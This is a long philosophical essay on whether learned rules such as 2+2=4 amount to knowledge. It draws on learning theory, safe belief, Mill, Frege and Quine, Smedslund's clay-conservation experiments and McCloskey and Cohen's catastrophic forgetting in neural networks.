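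Suppose a successful learner had no locking sequence. Then whenever its answer was correct, some continuation from the language would change that answer. We could build a text by adding such a continuation each time the learner's answer is correct, and then adding the next sentence from a complete list of the language so that nothing is left out. The learner would never settle on a correct answer on this text, so it would not be successful, which contradicts the assumption.

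A successful learner always settles on an answer, but it may never become locked, because further examples could still change that answer. Suppose a learner must identify a set of numbers from its members. It always answers "the even numbers", except that the first time it receives 10 twice in a row, it answers "the multiples of 10" once and then returns to "the even numbers" for good. It succeeds on every text for the even numbers. If 10 never comes twice in a row, the learner is right throughout, yet two tens in a row could change its answer at any point. The run 10, 10, 2 would lock it, but a text need not contain that run.

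*Learning from Informants* (2018) extends the theorem to data that include labelled negative cases, a setting closer to sums marked right or wrong. The one-weight network from the first section locks after one correctly labelled sum of two odd numbers. Its weight is then 0.5 and it answers "even". Every further true label raises the weight, so no amount of true data can change the answer. But if the next label were false, the weight would fall to −0.12 and the answer would change to "odd".

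The guarantee covers only data from the source the learner was learning about. Retraining a network on false sums changes the source, and so does switching from addition to reversing digits, as Marek and colleagues did with their small language model. The theorem doesn't apply in either case, even to an ideal learner. A network that loses its rule this way may therefore have learned it as well as learning theory could require.

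### True information and any information at all

Baltag and Smets (2008), in *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision*, distinguished beliefs that survive any true information from beliefs that survive any information, true or false. They called the first kind "safe belief" and reserved "knowledge" for the second.

Van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, explain the difference with models in which a person ranks by plausibility the possibilities she has not ruled out. She believes whatever is true in the most plausible ones. Her belief is safe if it is true in the actual situation and in every possibility she ranks at least as high. She knows something, in this very strict sense, if it is true in every possibility she has not ruled out.

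Suppose a birdwatcher arrives on an island and considers three possibilities, with the most plausible first:

1. The island has hundreds of ravens, all black.
2. It has a dozen ravens, all black.
3. It has a dozen ravens, one of them white.

The second possibility is the actual one. She believes that there are hundreds of ravens, which is false, and that they are all black, which is true. New information rules out possibilities, but true information never rules out the actual one. True information can therefore leave her with all three possibilities, the first two, the last two, or only the second. In each case, the ravens are all black in the highest-ranked possibility that remains, so no true information can make her give up her belief about their colour.

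But suppose a friend she trusts completely tells her, falsely, that one raven is white. She rules out the first two possibilities and now believes there is a white raven. So she did not know, in the strict sense, that all the ravens were black. She does know that each raven is black or not black, because this is true in all three possibilities and remains true whichever of them she rules out.

If she had ranked the third possibility above the second, her belief that all the ravens are black would still have been true, but not safe. Learning the true fact that there are only a dozen ravens would have ruled out the first possibility and left the one with a white raven ranked highest. Van Benthem and Smets describe a similar case as a correct belief held for a wrong reason.

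The learner can't tell by introspection whether her belief is safe, because that depends on which possibility is actual. She could have had the same ranking and beliefs even if the island had contained a white raven.

This matters for the argument from retraining because false data can destroy a safe belief. Baltag and Smets linked safe belief to the philosopher Keith Lehrer's idea of knowledge that no truth can undermine. If knowing a rule requires only safe belief, a system that loses the rule to false data may have known it. If knowing also requires surviving false information, the system did not know its rule, but by that standard no ornithologist knows the colour of ravens either. The strict sense is also too generous, because it credits the birdwatcher with knowing every theorem that is true in all possibilities, including those nobody has proved.

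### Plato's problem without the reasons

Clark Glymour and Kevin Kelly applied learning theory to the *Meno* in their 1992 paper "Thoroughly Modern Meno". Schulte and Juhl cite it for the view that the dialogue's central problem is underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits many general claims. Socrates wants to know what all virtues have in common. Meno can list examples, such as the virtue of a man and that of a woman, but many general accounts would fit any such list, just as many grue hypotheses fit a handful of green emeralds. Meno then asks how Socrates would recognise the right account if he happened to find it.

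According to learning theory, a learner might not need to recognize the truth in order to find it. An ornithologist who supposes that all ravens are black until she sees one that isn't can reach the truth about ravens and keep it without knowing that she has. Inquiry can succeed in this sense even if the soul did not learn everything before birth, as Socrates suggests it did in Plato's *Meno*. It does require some assumptions about which answers are possible, because these determine whether any learner is guaranteed to find the right one.

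This recasting leaves out the understanding of why an opinion is true, which is what Socrates wanted when he talked about tying opinions down. Schulte defines a learner as a function from observations to hypotheses, and he says explicitly that this treats the learner as a black box. One boy might generalise the rule about the diagonal from a single measured square, while another follows the four steps of the proof. Learning theory counts them as the same learner, because both would be right from the first square and neither would ever have to change his answer, whatever squares he examined later.

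The page of false measurements from the previous section might distinguish the two boys, because only the boy who understood the steps would have a reason to dismiss it. But if the theorem is necessary, measuring a real square correctly could never produce those figures, so a theory limited to correct observations excludes this test. A theorist could include mistaken measurements in the possible data and detect the boys' different responses, but treating the boys as black boxes would still leave out the understanding that explains the difference.

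## Whether experience could teach that two and two make five

If arithmetic is necessary, no correct observation can count against it. James Fitzjames Stephen, an English barrister, thought he could describe observations that would. In *Essays by a Barrister*, published anonymously in 1862, he imagined a world where a fifth thing comes into existence whenever anyone puts two pairs together, or even thinks of them together. People there would always count five. Stephen concluded that two and two might have made five, and that we feel certain they make four only because we see examples almost constantly. He added that a boy who has just learned his tables is fairly sure of twice two but much less sure of seven times nine, and that he would become less sure of twice two as well if his teacher told him it was five.

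Mill quoted the passage with approval in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865). He took it to show that people with minds like ours could have found a different arithmetic conceivable if nature had been different.

### What examples can teach

Mill's opponents held that examples alone cannot show that a rule must hold. Leibniz, in *New Essays on Human Understanding* (trans. Jonathan Bennett, 2005), pointed out that the Greeks and Romans had always seen day turn into night within twenty-four hours. They would have been wrong to think that this happens everywhere, because it doesn't near the North Pole, or that it must happen even in Greece, because the sun might one day cease to exist.

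Leibniz called people who rely on past regularities without asking what explains them "simple empirics." He compared them to animals, which are easy to trap because they expect a situation that looks familiar to turn out as it did before. A regularity can fail when the factors behind it change, so wise people look for its cause to know when to expect exceptions. He thought the truths of arithmetic were different because their proof doesn't depend on examples, though we might never think of them without the senses. Experiments can only support the reasoning, just as checking a long calculation helps us catch slips.

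David Hume drew a similar line in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He called it a relation of ideas that three times five is half of thirty, which we can discover just by thinking, and a matter of fact that the sun will rise tomorrow, the opposite of which we can conceive without contradiction. Stephen's world challenges this division because it seems to let us conceive of a sum being false.

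Kant agreed that experience cannot teach us that something must be so, but he didn't think we could find the number twelve only by analysing the ideas of seven, five and addition. He thought we have to construct it, for instance by counting on our fingers. This construction, in his view, relies on a form our minds give to all experience, so no experience could be an exception to the sum.

Mill accepted that examples cannot prove that a rule must hold, and he gave up the claim that the rules of arithmetic must. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he classed the propositions of arithmetic as "generalizations from experience". In his view, we learn that three is two and one by separating three pebbles into a pair and a single pebble, and every later case agrees. He held the same view of geometry, whose theorems he regarded as laws of nature that people could have discovered by observation and experiment.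 He called its supposedly superior certainty "an illusion".

Mill also proposed an explanation for why arithmetic feels necessary. If two ideas have always occurred together, we may become unable to separate them and then mistake this acquired inability for an insight. In his book on Hamilton, he argued that we cannot tell which it is by looking inward, writing that "we certainly do not know by intuition what knowledge is intuitive". We can observe how convinced we are now, but a conviction that is instant and effortless may have taken years to form.

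Mill's motive was political, as Leslie Stephen, the barrister's younger brother, explained in *Mill's Logic*. Mill thought that bad institutions were supported by false philosophy, by which he meant the doctrine that we know some truths by intuition. Mathematics was that doctrine's strongest case. Leslie Stephen also reported Mill's argument about the burden of proof. Nobody doubts that all men die, yet for most of history the only evidence was that all earlier men had died. Since experience alone can produce complete conviction, anyone who thinks arithmetic has another source has to show what it is.

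Mill was right that finding a sum obvious does not prove it true. Someone who grew up in the barrister's world would probably find "two and two make five" as obvious as we find the usual sum. But Mill's opponents can meet the burden of proof he places on them by proving that two and two make four.

### Proving the sum

Write S(n) for the number that comes after n. The numerals then have these definitions:

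2 = S(1), 3 = S(2), 4 = S(3)

Addition needs two rules. Adding 1 to a number gives the next number, and adding the number after b gives the number after a + b:

a + 1 = S(a)

a + S(b) = S(a + b)

The proof is a series of substitutions:

1. 2 + 2 = 2 + S(1), by the definition of 2.
2. 2 + S(1) = S(2 + 1), by the rule for adding S(b).
3. S(2 + 1) = S(S(2)), by the rule for adding 1.
4. S(S(2)) = S(3) = 4, by the definitions of 3 and 4.

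To show that 2 + 2 isn't 5 as well as 4, we need to assume that 1 isn't the successor of any number and that different numbers have different successors. If 4 and 5 were the same, 3 and 4 would also have to be the same, then 2 and 3, and then 1 and 2. But 2 is the successor of 1, so 1 would be the successor of a number, which contradicts the first assumption.

Only the rules in this argument could depend on observation, because the definitions just fix what the numerals mean and the steps just replace one expression with another. The rule for adding S(b) is easy to overlook. Leibniz overlooked it in his own proof, later in the *New Essays*, where he wrote 2 + 2 as 2 + 1 + 1, then as 3 + 1, and then as 4. In *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884), the German logician Gottlob Frege pointed out that Leibniz had left out the brackets. The proof needs 2 + (1 + 1) to equal (2 + 1) + 1, which Leibniz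 assumed without saying so.

If "+" means putting things together on a table, the barrister's world breaks this rule. Suppose a fifth thing appears only when a pair meets a pair. Someone who brings two pairs together then has five things, but if she adds one thing to a pair and then another to the resulting three, she has four. The total depends on how she groups them. Marbles in our world don't behave like this, and Mill was right at least that we know this only because we have handled marbles and similar objects.

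### The sum and its applications

Frege answered that Mill had confused a sum with its applications. Pouring two measures of one liquid into five of another gives seven only if the liquids don't react in a way that changes their volume. Fifty millilitres of water mixed with fifty of pure alcohol make about 96 millilitres. Chemists concluded that the molecules pack more closely in the mixture, not that 50 + 50 is 96.

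Physics has a more dramatic case. Physicists used to assume that speeds in the same direction simply add up. According to the theory of relativity, if a ship passes us at half the speed of light and fires a probe forwards at half the speed of light relative to the ship, the probe passes us at this fraction of the speed of light:

(0.5 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.8

Experiment overturned the rule that speeds simply add, which had seemed obvious. But the formula that replaced it still uses ordinary addition. For two speeds of 0.5 times the speed of light, its numerator is 0.5 + 0.5, which equals 1.

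A follower of Mill might object that Frege has protected arithmetic by emptying it. If the rules merely define "+", it may seem surprising that sums tell us anything about marbles. But we can state the sum as a claim about things, without using addition at all:

If exactly two things are F, exactly two things are G, and nothing is both F and G, then exactly four things are F or G.

Suppose the two Fs are a and b, and the two Gs are c and d. These are four different things because nothing is both F and G. Anything that is F or G must be one of them.

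This claim is also true in the barrister's world. Let F mean "belonged to the left-hand pair" and G mean "belonged to the right-hand pair". Exactly four things belonged to one pair or the other, even if five are now on the table, because the fifth belonged to neither. So the rule that putting things together leaves their number unchanged is false in that world, but two and two still make four.

### What people in the strange world should believe

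People who live there would be right to expect five things whenever they put two pairs together. A shopkeeper who ordered four bags for two pairs of things would be one bag short. Shopkeepers might well say "two and two make five", and that would be true as a rule about what ends up on the counter.

But they could also find out why they count five things. If someone ties a ribbon to each of the four things before bringing the pairs together, she will find four things with ribbons and one without. She should conclude that bringing the pairs together created the fifth thing. She can then describe her world with our arithmetic, as 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

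Stephen made this harder by supposing that the fifth thing appears even when someone only thinks of the pairs together, so that nobody could look at the four alone. The ribbons might still help, but we could extend the story so that a fifth ribbon appears too, then a fifth name in any list of four, and eventually an extra symbol in every written proof. People in that world might believe in five all their lives, with no way to find the mistake. But the world would then be interfering with their reasoning as well as with the things on their tables. The story would show that people can be deceived about a sum, not that the sum could have been different.

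Suppose two travellers arrive from our world, one who learned the sum from examples and one who also understands the proof. On the first day both wrongly expect four things on the table, and after a week both expect five. An observer who asks them only how many things there will be can't tell them apart, and might think both have given up their old rule.

The observer would learn more by asking how many of the five things were there before the pairs met. The traveller who understands the proof will say four, because she has changed her mind only about tables. Her companion may say the same if it occurs to him that one of the five may have appeared when the pairs met. But if he learned the sum only as a summary of what happens to objects, that summary has failed, and he can reasonably replace it with a new one.

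### Whether any belief is safe from revision

Mill could still reply that the proof relies on logic, which he thought also came from experience. The American philosopher W. V. Quine developed a subtler version of this view in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that observations test our beliefs in groups. A woman who predicts four things on the table relies on the sum, but also assumes that she counted correctly, that her eyes are working and that nothing has appeared. If she then counts five, she can infer that something in the group is false, but not which belief to give up. She will keep the sum because abandoning it would force changes almost everywhere else. Quine thought that arithmetic differs from other beliefs only in degree, and that "no statement is immune to revision". As an example, he mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law that every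 statement is either true or false.

One answer is that a person who stops accepting that 2 + 2 = 4 may only have changed what the words mean. If someone uses "5" for the number after 3, she can write 2 + 2 = 5 without disagreeing with anybody. Quine himself similarly argued in *Philosophy of Logic* (1970) that a person who tries to deny a law of logic has only changed the subject.

A deeper objection is that weighing evidence already requires logic and arithmetic. To see that a count of five conflicts with her prediction, the woman has to recognise that her assumptions together imply four, and that the same collection can't contain exactly four things and exactly five. If she were ready to give up those principles too, she would have no reason to revise anything. To report that the fifth thing appeared in 1,000 trials out of 1,000, she has to count the trials. If she uses Bayes' rule to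 work out how confident she should be, she has to add, multiply and divide, and she can hardly trust such a long calculation if she concludes from it that she should doubt 2 + 2 = 4.

Quine's defenders can answer with an image he borrowed from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, in which sailors rebuilding their ship at sea can replace any plank as long as they stand on the others. Similarly, we might use some parts of logic to correct another. This is a good reply for many principles, but it doesn't show that every principle can be revised. Hilary Putnam, who helped to found learning theory, argued in 1968 that quantum mechanics gave us reason to drop one of the classical laws of logic. Ten years later he argued that we can't rationally revise at least one principle, namely that not every statement is both true and false. Anyone who gave that up would lose the difference between accepting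 a claim and rejecting it.

The sum of two and two is not quite as basic as that, and Quine was probably right that we can't list in advance everything we will never reconsider. But he didn't describe any evidence that would make it reasonable to give up this sum. A count of five would not be enough, because we could always explain it by supposing that something appeared, which would require us to revise much less of what we believe.

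### Three earplugs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, tried to describe evidence that would persuade him that 2 + 2 is not 4 in his 2007 post *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3*. A reader had written that he couldn't conceive of a situation that would make 2 + 2 = 4 false, so perhaps his belief in it was unconditional. Yudkowsky couldn't conceive of one either, but he could easily imagine a situation that would convince him that the sum was 3.

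One morning he puts two earplugs next to two others and finds that there are three, although none has vanished. When he pictures this, he can get four only if an extra one appears from nowhere. His calculator and Google both give 3. His memory is the only evidence against it, and he decides that a fault in his brain must have raised every remembered sum by one, or that someone has tampered with him. He says the same kind of evidence convinces him now that two and two make four: what he observes, what he can visualise, and what other people agree on.

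The earplugs are weak evidence in this story. On their own they would make anyone look for one that had rolled away, and he would have to check his belief that none has vanished. His mental picture matters much more, and it is the nearest thing on his list to a proof. But if 3 still means the number after 2, the picture must be wrong. The four-step proof gives S(3) for 2 + 2. If the answer were also 3, then 3 and 4 would be the same number, and so would 2 and 3, and 1 and 2. He would be a few steps from a contradiction and would have to miss it every time he checked. So he must have damaged reasoning as well as surprising evidence, which makes his situation more like the geometer's stroke than her page of bad measurements.

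Yudkowsky could accept this, since a person whose reasoning had failed in this way might not be able to tell. His main point was that "unconditional facts are not the same as unconditional beliefs". A fact may hold whatever happens, but a person's belief in it depends on a brain that might not have been working properly. He argued that a belief can be correct only by coincidence unless some process connects it to reality. Following a proof is such a process, but the belief then depends on the steps of the argument instead of on earplugs. So the reader was wrong to infer that his belief was unconditional, but he could still be right that no number of earplugs would be a good reason to give it up.

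### Seeming to see that something must be so

People can also think they have seen that a rule must hold when they haven't. In 1879 the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years.

Kempe started from the fact that every map has a region with no more than five neighbours. He removed that region, supposed that the rest of the map was already four-coloured, and then tried to put the region back. If its neighbours used only three colours, the fourth was free. If they used all four, he freed one by swapping two colours along a connected chain of regions. This works for a region with four neighbours. For one with five, he sometimes needed two swaps, and he showed that each was harmless. In 1890 Percy Heawood drew a map on which each swap is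 harmless alone, but making both gives the same colour to two regions that share a border.

Heawood's map was a counterexample to a step in the proof, but it can still be coloured with four colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. For eleven years, then, Kempe's readers believed a necessary truth and felt that they understood why it must hold, when they did not. Colouring more maps would never have exposed the error, because every map would have confirmed the theorem.

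Frege made a worse mistake. He wanted to derive arithmetic from laws of logic alone, and one of his laws implied that for every condition there is a collection of exactly the things that meet it. In 1902 Russell wrote to him about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. So Frege, who gave the best reply to Mill, had accepted a contradictory principle as a law of logic. He admitted afterwards that it had never seemed as obvious to him as his other laws.

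These cases support Mill's warning about the feeling of necessity. Hume had already observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that no mathematician fully trusts a new result at first. Confidence grows with each check of the proof, and grows further when colleagues approve. Kempe's colleagues approved his proof, but it was still wrong. A proof as short as that of 2 + 2 = 4 carries much less risk of error, but still some.

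A learner can also resist false evidence without having a valid proof. In April 1975, before anyone had proved the four-colour theorem, the American writer Martin Gardner published a map of 110 regions and claimed, as an April Fool's joke, that it needed five colours. Readers sent him colourings that used only four.

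## Children who learned that clay keeps its weight and were shown the opposite

In 1961 the Norwegian psychologist Jan Smedslund tested some children aged five to seven who believed that a lump of clay keeps its weight when its shape changes. He made it look as if the weight had changed, which put them in a position rather like that of the people in the barrister's world. Some of the children had learned the rule during his experiments by checking it on a balance, and the others already followed it when he met them. If reasons make an opinion more stable, as Plato thought, children who understand the rule should be less likely to give it up than children who have only seen it confirmed.

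### Piaget's test

Smedslund's test came from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. An experimenter shows a child two balls of clay that weigh the same, rolls one into a sausage while the child watches, and asks whether they still weigh the same. Psychologists say that a child who answers yes without weighing them again conserves weight. Piaget had similar tests for other quantities. *Inhibitory control and visuo-spatial reversibility in Piaget's seminal number conservation task* describes the one for number, in which the experimenter sets out two matching rows of objects and then spreads one out. Children under seven tend to say the longer row has more.

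Gelman and Baillargeon (1983), in *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, give Piaget's estimates of the age at which children pass each test: six or seven for number, eight for the amount of clay and ten for its weight. By these estimates, Smedslund's untrained children passed the weight test early.

Piaget thought that a child who conserves sees that the weights must match, rather than just expecting them to, and can say why. She can explain that nobody has added or removed any clay (which Piaget called identity), that she could roll the sausage back into a ball (reversibility), and that the sausage is longer than the ball but also thinner (compensation). He held that these reasons belong to a single system of thought that children build for themselves.

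A child might also learn to give the right answer without any of these reasons. According to Zroback's *Inducing Liquid Conservation in Children Using a Modified Halford Learning Theory Model*, Smedslund called this a "pseudo concept". He expected contrary evidence to expose it.

### The missing clay

The rule was hard to teach. Lister (1971), in *Children's Understanding of Quantity*, summarises several of Smedslund's attempts. In one experiment the children improved, but those he had trained improved no more than those he hadn't. In another he let children discover that size is a poor guide to weight, but this had almost no effect. He had more success when he asked children to predict how the weight of a reshaped piece would compare with that of the other piece, then let them check with a balance. After enough practice, some gave the right answers.

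He then tested these children alongside others who had conserved weight from the start. He changed the shape of one piece as before, but secretly removed some of the clay so that the balance tipped. Psychologists call this procedure extinction, a term they borrowed from experiments on conditioned habits.

None of the trained children kept the rule. About half of the untrained children did, and they suggested that some clay must have fallen on the floor or that Smedslund had taken it. Smedslund had in fact taken some, although they hadn't seen him do it. Like the geometer with her page of bad measurements, these children kept the rule and looked for the mistake.

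Lister adds that, when explaining their answers, trained children in such studies mentioned what they had found on the balance, while untrained children gave an argument.

This looks like good evidence for Plato, but the groups were small, with about a dozen children in each, and about half of the untrained children gave up the rule too. Smedslund also couldn't randomly assign children to work out the rule for themselves. Those who had done so by age seven may have been cleverer than the rest, and that could matter. Zroback mentions a 1967 study by Brison and Bereiter in which intelligence made no difference to how much training children needed, but children with intellectual disabilities gave up the rule much sooner.

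The untrained children had probably also had longer to get used to the rule, and long experience can make a belief hard to give up even without insight. Suppose a child sees the balance tip and thinks of two explanations, that the rule has failed or that someone has interfered with the clay. Either would fully explain what she sees, so which is more likely depends only on how likely she thought each was beforehand. If she had put the chance of interference at 1 in 200 and the chance of the rule failing at 1 in 50, she should now think it four times as likely that the rule has failed. If years of handling clay had lowered her estimate of the rule failing to 1 in 5,000, she should think interference 25 times as likely. Mill could have explained Smedslund's result this way without mentioning reasons.

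The trained children had learned the rule from the balance, so when the same balance showed the opposite, they had nothing else to check the new result against.

### Later attempts

Other psychologists got different results. Storm, in *A cross-cultural comparison of weight and number conservation* (1967), chose 24 children in British Columbia, half of them Indigenous and half white, who already conserved both number and weight. None had needed training, so by Smedslund's reasoning many of them should have resisted the contrary evidence, but most gave up the rule within three trials. Storm also tried to teach the rule to 28 other children with Smedslund's balance method and a variation on it, but they improved no more than 23 children who had no training. Some children in every group began to conserve between the tests, so a trained child who learns the rule may not have learned it from the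 training.

Amaiwa (1973), in *A Study on Piaget's Concept of Conservation*, found the reverse in Japan. To train 129 children who did not yet conserve, she added or removed material and then reshaped it so that the larger piece looked smaller. She later tried to extinguish conservation of number, weight, length and area in 96 children, some of whom had learned it through training and some without. Almost all resisted. Amaiwa concluded that the trained and untrained children had essentially the same concept.

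Zroback used water instead of clay and worked with 60 Canadian children, mostly about seven years old. Twenty already conserved. Another 20 had a lesson in which they saw that a taller container holds more if its length and width stay the same, and that a change in one dimension can make up for a change in another. The remaining 20 had no lesson, and none learned to conserve.

The next day, nine of the 20 children who had had the lesson passed the test, and six days after it seven did. Zroback then gave each of those seven children six trials in which he had added or removed water so that the amounts no longer matched. He did the same with the 16 untrained children who passed. None of the 23 gave up the rule.

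Zroback's study doesn't show whether his training succeeded because it supplied reasons, or whether Smedslund's failed because it supplied only results. All seven of Zroback's trained children could explain their answers, for example by saying that one container was higher but the other was fatter. But all 16 untrained children could explain theirs too, so he had no children who conserved without a reason and might have given in. Storm's results don't fit the idea that reasons made the difference, unless her untrained children understood less than Piaget's theory would lead us to expect.

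An experiment could separate the two influences by randomly assigning children to be taught with results alone or with reasons. The experimenters would tamper with the clay only once both groups gave the right answer equally often and with equal confidence. Comparing trained children with untrained ones is a poor substitute, because "trained" covers very different histories. Gelman and Baillargeon argue that when a little training is enough, the child probably had some understanding already. They describe a 1978 experiment by Gold in which 29 children of about five and a half spent eight trials counting the objects in two rows and saying whether the numbers were the same. Afterwards, 22 of them passed one test of number conservation and 20 passed another. Six weeks later, 19 of the 29 also passed a test with liquid, which they had never practised. None of the 19 children in the comparison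 group passed any of the tests. Counting a few rows of objects could hardly have taught the first group about liquids from nothing.

Trained children can also give reasons for their answers. Gelman and Baillargeon report that in a 1975 experiment by Botvin and Murray, children who learned conservation by watching or talking to children who already understood it did not simply repeat what they had heard. The learners tended to say that nobody had added or taken anything away, while the children they learned from more often mentioned reversibility or compensation.

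Giving up the rule can also mean several things. After Smedslund has removed some clay, the reshaped piece is lighter, and a child who says so is correct. If she has noticed that pieces get lighter whenever he handles them, she should predict that the next one will too. She may then have learned something only about Smedslund. Like the traveller who expects five things on the table, she might still say that clay keeps its weight when nobody interferes with it.

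Or she may be going along with an adult. Gelman and Baillargeon describe work by McGarrigle and Donaldson showing that children between four and six are much more likely to conserve if a naughty teddy bear disturbs the objects by accident. When an adult deliberately rearranges something and then repeats a question, a child may assume that the answer is supposed to change. Even adults do this, as Gerald Winer and colleagues reported in 1992, when many college students who were asked whether they weigh more walking or running picked one.

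### A law of nature

A more basic objection applies to using these experiments to test whether children see that a rule must hold. The rule that clay keeps its weight is a law of physics, and logic does not guarantee it.

The reasons Piaget's children gave are sensible, but none of them proves that the clay keeps its weight. A stretched rubber band goes back to its old length when we let go of it, so reversibility doesn't guarantee that a quantity stayed the same in between. A steel rod grows when we heat it, although nobody has added any steel. The child who points out that the sausage is longer but thinner hasn't measured the two changes, so she can't know that they cancel exactly. Even if they do, that shows only that the volume is unchanged. She would still need to know that weight doesn't depend on shape, and we can describe without contradicting ourselves a world in which gravity pulls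 harder on flat things than on round ones.

Strictly speaking, the rule is false even in our world, because gravity weakens with distance from the centre of the Earth. If someone flattens a ball of clay five centimetres across into a pancake one centimetre thick, its middle moves two centimetres closer to the ground, and it becomes about six parts in a billion heavier. No school balance could detect this, but even so small an exception means the rule isn't a necessary truth.

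Scientists have tested the related law that chemical reactions conserve mass. The German chemist Hans Landolt spent years around 1900 weighing sealed glass vessels before and after the substances inside had reacted. At first he found small losses, which he eventually traced to the effects of heat and moisture on the glass. Like the children who looked for clay on the floor, he tried to explain the loss without giving up the law, but he also took seriously the possibility that the law was wrong. According to relativity, it is very slightly wrong. When hydrogen and oxygen form water and the heat escapes, the water has about one part in six billion less mass than the gases had.

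A child who stops believing in conservation of weight when a working balance contradicts it may be reasoning well. The balance has been reliable so far, and she has no reason to suspect a friendly adult of stealing clay. She would be revising her belief in response to evidence, like the birdwatcher who sees a black swan. The children who kept believing the rule were also reasonable, provided they had enough other evidence for it. But if they thought that the weights *had* to match whatever happened, they mistook an empirical rule for a necessary one.

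Conservation of number is closer to what Piaget needed, a rule that a child can see must hold. If a row contains seven counters, and none appears or disappears when someone spreads it out, it must still contain seven. We learn from experience that counters don't usually appear or disappear, but we need no further law about rows to reach the conclusion. With weight, a child who knows that all the clay is still there also needs a physical law to conclude that it weighs the same.

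### Rules of logic

Piaget also studied relations that don't depend on how clay behaves. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* gives simple examples of two of them, transitive inference and class inclusion. Someone who knows that Mary is taller than Sue but shorter than John can work out by transitive inference that John is taller than Sue. Class inclusion means that a class contains everything in its parts, so a shop that sells apples and other fruit must have more fruit than apples.

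In the usual test of class inclusion, a child sees six roses and four tulips and has to say whether there are more roses or more flowers. Young children typically say roses. According to *The class inclusion question*, Piaget wanted to know whether the child judges it *necessary* that the whole includes the part. A right answer doesn't show this, because the child could count ten flowers and six roses and report that there are more flowers, just as she might count the swans on a lake and report that most are white.

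To distinguish knowing a rule from seeing that it must hold, the American psychologist Ellen Markman asked children in 1978, in effect, whether anyone could change things so that the part outnumbered the whole. Some children who could solve the ordinary class-inclusion problem thought this was possible. Gelman and Baillargeon conclude that most children conserve number by six or seven but don't truly understand class inclusion until nine or ten. This is some evidence against the idea that a child who conserves already has a general grasp of what must be so.

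Markman's question is better than Smedslund's balance for finding out whether a child understands that a rule must hold, because nobody has to deceive the child and she has no misleading evidence to consider. She only has to say whether the rule could fail. But a child may understand why adding roses always adds flowers without understanding a question about what is possible.

Children seem to manage transitive inferences earlier, although it is not obvious how. Gelman and Baillargeon describe a 1971 experiment by Bryant and Trabasso in which young children learned which stick was longer in each neighbouring pair of five coloured sticks, A (the longest) to E (the shortest). The sticks stood in a box with only their tops showing, all at the same height, so the children had to remember the answers by colour. The experimenters then asked about B and D, which the children had never compared.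 This was the crucial question because B and D had each been longer in one pair and shorter in another, while A had always been longer and E always shorter. The children did much better than chance, and those who remembered the B–C and C–D pairs did best.

Trabasso later found evidence that children and adults imagine the sticks in a row and read the answer off the picture. Some psychologists have taken this to mean that the children weren't really reasoning. But if B comes before C in the picture and C comes before D, then D can't come before B, so the picture could show a child why the answer must be right, much as the drawing in the sand could show Meno's slave why the diagonal was the right side. Bryant and Trabasso asked only which stick was longer, so we can't tell from their test whether the children saw this or merely read off an answer.

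Smedslund's trick would reveal more if the experimenter let a child weigh three lumps of clay in pairs and secretly swapped pieces between weighings, so that the balance showed A heavier than B, B heavier than C, and C heavier than A. A child who has learned only to predict the balance might accept this as another fact about clay, just as one football team can beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. But if each lump has a single weight that stays the same, the three results can't all be correct. A child who understands this doesn't need years of experience with clay to know that something changed between the weighings or that the balance was wrong.

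## A network that learned to add one and then learned to add two

A network can lose what it has learned even when nothing in its new training contradicts it, whereas a child who saw Smedslund's balance tip had at least some evidence against her rule. In 1989, the American psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported the classic case, in which they taught a network to add one to a number and then to add two. They wanted to know whether such networks could model human memory, and they chose that order because it seemed closer to how children learn arithmetic.

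### Seventeen sums, then seventeen more

In *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) rebuilt the network and described its design. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with each unit connected to every unit in the next layer. Twelve input units represented the first digit in the problem, twelve represented the second, and four indicated the operation, such as plus or times. Half of the output units gave the tens digit of the answer and half gave the ones digit.

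Each digit switched on three neighbouring units out of its twelve. Zero used units 1 to 3, one used units 2 to 4, two used units 3 to 5, and so on up to nine. Digits that differed by one therefore had two units in common, and digits that differed by more than two had none. The researchers took the network's answer to be the number whose pattern was closest to its output.

McCloskey and Cohen first trained their network on the 17 "ones facts", from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. After about 35 passes through these sums, every output unit was within 0.1 of its target. They then trained the network on the 17 "twos facts" alone and kept testing it on the ones facts.

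The network got 57% of the ones right after one pass through the twos, and 30% after two passes. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that accuracy fell to 20% within five passes and to 1% after five more, and that by the fifteenth pass the network got none of the ones right.

None of the twos facts contradicts any of the ones facts. For example, 2 + 3 can be 5 and 1 + 3 can still be 4. Two of the sums, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, were in both sets, with the same answers, yet the network got much worse at these too when training on the twos began.

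When McCloskey and Cohen trained the same network on sums drawn at random from the whole addition table for the digits 1 to 9, it learned them all. So the network had enough capacity for both the ones and the twos, but training on the twos alone didn't produce weights that solved both.

### How one correct example can spoil another

A single unit with two weights is enough to show how this happens. For inputs x₁ and x₂, its output is:

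w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Both weights start at 1, so the unit correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). An engineer now trains it to give 0 for the input (1, 0), for which it currently gives 1. The loss is half the squared error, and its gradient is:

(output − target) × (x₁, x₂)

For the new example this is (1, 0). With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step lowers w₁ to 0.5 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The new answer improves from 1 to 0.5, but the old answer falls from 2 to 1.5. Each further step halves w₁ again. As w₁ approaches 0, the new answer approaches the right value and the old answer approaches 1.

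The weights (0, 2) would have fit both examples, and the engineer could have found them by alternating between the two in training. Each time she trains on the new example and then on the old one, the network's answer to the old example returns to 2 and w₁ shrinks by a quarter. After ten rounds the weights are about (0.06, 1.94).

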